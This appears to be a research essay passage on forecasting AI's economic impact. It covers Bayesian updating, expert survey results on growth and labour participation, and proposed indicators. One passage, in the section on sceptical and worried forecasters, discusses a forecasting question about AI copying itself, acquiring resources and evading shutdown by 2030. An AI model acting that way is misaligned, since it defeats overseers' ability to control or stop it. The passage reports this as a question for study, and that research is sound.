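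Steady employment, low unemployment and average output growth mostly reflect the same underlying fact, so they should not be counted as three separate pieces of evidence. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.78, would lower the forecast to about 10%, but these three should leave it closer to 16%.

### What each position predicted for 2023–2026

The likelihoods should come from predictions people made before they saw the data. Afterwards, they can easily decide that a theory implied steady employment all along, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, so the evidence counts less against the theory.

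Few people on the rapid-takeoff side predicted early economic effects. One exception is Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of Quora, whom *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes. In February 2023 he bet that within four years US growth would start to reach, for example, 3% instead of 2%, largely because of AI. The table lists his prediction alongside others from people who hold different positions.

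| Position | Prediction | Made in | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual diffusion | Economic effects take decades, Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Fits, but they gave no figures |
| Bottlenecked growth | No singularity for most of a century, Nordhaus | 2015 | Fits |
| Bottlenecked growth | Productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, Acemoglu | 2024 | One estimate puts the gain at a third to a half of that already |
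| Rapid takeoff | US growth of 3%, largely because of AI, D'Angelo | 2023 | Not so far, with a deadline of February 2027 |
| Rapid takeoff | Dated advances in AI ability, *AI 2027* | 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace in 2025 |
| Rapid takeoff | Unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years, Amodei | 2025 | Not so far, with a deadline of spring 2030 |

The theories of gradual diffusion and bottlenecked growth both implied steady employment and ordinary growth for these years, so the record is not evidence for one over the other. Nordhaus deserves the most credit for foresight because he wrote seven years before ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote after more than two years of flat statistics, although the evidence they used was much older. Jones and Tonetti published their simulations of weak links in March 2026, so data from earlier years can't be used to test the simulations.

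Rapid takeoff is harder to judge because its supporters predicted different things. Davidson's 2021 estimate concerned growth at some point this century and implied almost nothing about 2026. The flat statistics count against people like D'Angelo who expected growth to rise early, and slightly against Amodei's range, whose earliest date has passed.

Evidence about AI itself can shift a forecast in the opposite direction from evidence about its social effects. Suppose someone starts with 40% on gradual diffusion, 40% on bottlenecked growth and 20% on rapid takeoff. As illustrative likelihoods, suppose a flat economy is 90% likely under each of the first two scenarios and 50% likely under takeoff, while a measured doubling in the pace of research at an AI company is 30% likely under each of the first two and 60% likely under takeoff.

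| Position | Starting probability | After the flat economy | After the research speedup as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual diffusion | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| Bottlenecked growth | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| Rapid takeoff | 20% | 12% | 22% |

With these numbers, the two observations nearly cancel out. A forecaster who thinks the speedup comes from a one-off cause, or that the feedback behind it is too weak to sustain itself, would use a ratio nearer 1 for the second step and end up close to 12%.

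### What experts expect from faster AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the best record of what experts think powerful AI would do to the US economy. Karger and colleagues recruited economists who publish on AI or growth, staff of leading AI companies, policy researchers at US think tanks, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they invited completed it. Just two of the 69 economists in the final sample were in the category for well-known figures such as Nobel laureates. The economists were also younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers adjusted the results for experience and region.

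Participants gave probabilities to three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI works with people across many fields. It can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
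- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, and participants could assume that regulation or habit would delay its use.

On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters were more cautious, giving 45% to slow progress and 13% to rapid. AI specialists put the chance of at least moderate progress at 62%, and the public put it at 59%.

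Participants then forecast the economy twice, once using their own beliefs about AI and once assuming the rapid scenario. The first number in each table cell is the median expectation, and the second is the median if progress is rapid. Growth is the annual average over the preceding five years. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

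| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

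Even the AI specialists' 5.3% is less than a fifth of the rate that defines explosive growth. The forecasts for work are more dramatic. Economists expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower after rapid progress than after slow progress, a difference of about 11 million people at today's population. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million lost jobs, but some of those people might leave work by choice if the country became much richer.

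The economists were less certain than their median forecasts suggest. When the researchers pooled the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress, they found about a 14% chance of participation below 45% and a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. In explaining their forecasts, economists most often cited the slow spread of earlier technologies. Forecasting Research Institute staff add that a number of them doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so before. That record is a useful guide only to the extent that past economies are comparable to one undergoing rapid AI progress.

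The institute hopes the survey will eventually show whose predictions to trust. The growth forecasts for 2030 will not help much, because the four groups' medians differ by only 0.1 points. The groups' forecasts differ more under rapid progress, but nobody can score those unless rapid progress happens.

### What the experts disagree about

METR's Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly share the same economics and differ over how capable AI will become. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in the economists' forecasts into four parts. For growth to 2030, the shares were:

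- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
- 16.1% from differences between economists about growth within the same scenario
- 4.9% from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- 0.3% from differences between economists about how likely the scenarios are

Only the 16.1% and the 0.3% measure disagreement between people, and the first is about fifty times as large. For participation in 2050, the corresponding figures are 39.7% and 0.2%. The economists' forecasts therefore differ mainly because they disagree about what powerful AI would do to the economy, and very little because they disagree about whether it will arrive.

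The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%. Because rapid progress raises the median growth forecast by only 0.8 points, moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by about 0.1 points (0.133 × 0.8). By contrast, the middle half of growth forecasts for the rapid scenario spans 1.6 points, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

The result depends on who took part. If the economists expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same difference in probability would change expected growth by almost 4 points, and whether powerful AI arrives would become a major source of disagreement. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the dispute between economists and the most optimistic people in the AI industry. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed the most extreme views. They also asked for full ranges only for the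 rapid scenario and for the economy overall, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, and some disagreement about AI's abilities may appear in their figures as disagreement about economics. Participants may also have kept their forecasts close to the historical data on their screens.

If the finding is right, higher test scores alone should not change these economists' growth forecasts much. Forecasts from a separate expert panel run by the institute are consistent with this. In February 2026, the panel's members thought rapid progress was more likely than the survey's participants had, but their economic forecasts were similar.

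### Sceptical and worried forecasters

In April and May 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and looked for evidence that would bring the two groups closer to agreement. The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The results are therefore only an indirect guide to forecasting economic transformation.

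Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. At the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, though some people credited the change to governments' growing interest in AI rather than the debate.

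The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts. They and the researchers suggested about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. A good crux has an answer that is both uncertain and important. In one of the study's examples, a forecaster sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't, which makes the question about as informative as the worried group's best ones.

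The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether independent testers would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A positive result would have raised the sceptics' median forecast tenfold, but they gave it only a 1% chance, so they expected to learn little from the answer. This is partly a consequence of Bayes' rule, because someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%.

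Economic data was less useful for updating forecasts of catastrophe. The worried group gave a 25% chance that US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and the sceptics gave 10%. Neither group's median forecast of catastrophe depended on whether this happened. Some participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and others thought 4% would not be very unusual by the standards of the 1980s and 1990s. These forecasts took about ten minutes each, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts that took longer. The 4% average has since become less likely. If growth averaged 2.5% for the first three years, it would have to average just over 5% for the remaining four.

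The two groups agreed about much else. The median worried participant gave an 88% chance, and the median sceptic 90%, that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed about when AI would have far greater power than people, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. As in the economists' survey, most of the dispute was about consequences and timing. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports a similar pattern in podcast debates about AI, including those about jobs, where people differed mainly over causes and forecasts and much less over moral values.

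The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for the worried group it was whether AI safety researchers would. Each group already trusted the people its question was about, so new evidence that persuades one group may be slow to persuade the other, even when both have seen it.

### Observations that would separate the views

Shenk proposes three tests that use existing public data, but he gives no thresholds or dates.

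Pay is one sign of whether AI is moving into harder work. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and teachers hold up, AI is probably limited to easy tasks. If wage gaps narrow across occupations faster than retraining can explain, AI is moving into harder work. But AI could take on much harder office work and still leave nurses' pay ahead, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Comparing pay in easy and hard office work, such as copywriting and law, would be a clearer test.

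The second is adoption in regulated sectors, especially health care, where a plateau would suggest that rules and liability are limiting the use of AI. The official survey counts any use of AI, so a useful test has to measure its use in medical decisions.

The third test is whether research speeds up. Shenk suggests tracking patents per dollar of research spending, the time from starting research to filing a patent, and success rates in clinical trials. The decisive sign would be research output that grows with spending on computing power instead of with the number of researchers. Patents follow discoveries by years, so this test will be slow.

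The table adds thresholds. Those from Karger and colleagues are economists' median forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios. A dagger (†) marks suggested thresholds that have no source.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Sign of slow change | Sign of fast change | Date | Source of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | 8% | 24% | 2030 | Karger and colleagues |
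| Growth in output per hour | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 3.2% | Average for 2025–2029 | Karger and colleagues |
| Participation rate | 62% (February 2026) | 61.5% | 59.1% | Start of 2030 | Karger and colleagues |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% (2024) | 2.3% | 7.4% | 2030 | Karger and colleagues |
| US output growth | 2.4% a year (2021–2025) | 2% | 3%, largely because of AI | February 2027 | D'Angelo |
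| Unemployment | Under 5% (2025) | Under 10% | 10% or more | Spring 2030 | Amodei |
| Lawyers' pay relative to electricians' pay | No general narrowing of wage gaps (May 2026) | Within 5% of its 2026 level | Down by 15% or more | 2029 | † |
| Doctors who use AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis | 12% (2024) | Under 20% | Over 40% | 2028 | † |
| Patents per dollar of research | No upturn in patents per researcher (May 2026) | Flat or falling | Three yearly rises in a row | 2030 | † |

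A collapse in AI investment would also be informative. Transformer suggests that a dramatic fall in spending on AI infrastructure could be an early sign that fears of total job loss were overstated. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly asked whether corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level or less by 2030. The worried group's median forecast of catastrophe was 10% if investment fell that far and about 26% if it did not.

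Output growth will be weak evidence of rapid AI progress even in 2030. In the economists' pooled forecasts for 2025–2029, growth averages about 3.4% under rapid progress, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and about 2.4% otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped and there is no other evidence, growth of 2.5% would lower the probability of rapid progress from 14% to about 9%. Growth of 5%, which the United States last sustained for five years in the 1960s, would raise it from 14% to only about 32%. Direct measures of AI use should distinguish the scenarios sooner, since economists expect three times as many AI-assisted hours after rapid progress as after slow progress.

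None of these indicators clearly distinguishes gradual diffusion from bottlenecked growth, because they would change slowly for years under either view. Comparing firms built around AI from the start with established rivals would be a better test. If the AI-based firms produce twice as much per worker by 2029†, reorganisation is probably the main obstacle. A small lead would suggest that the obstacle is work that AI cannot do.
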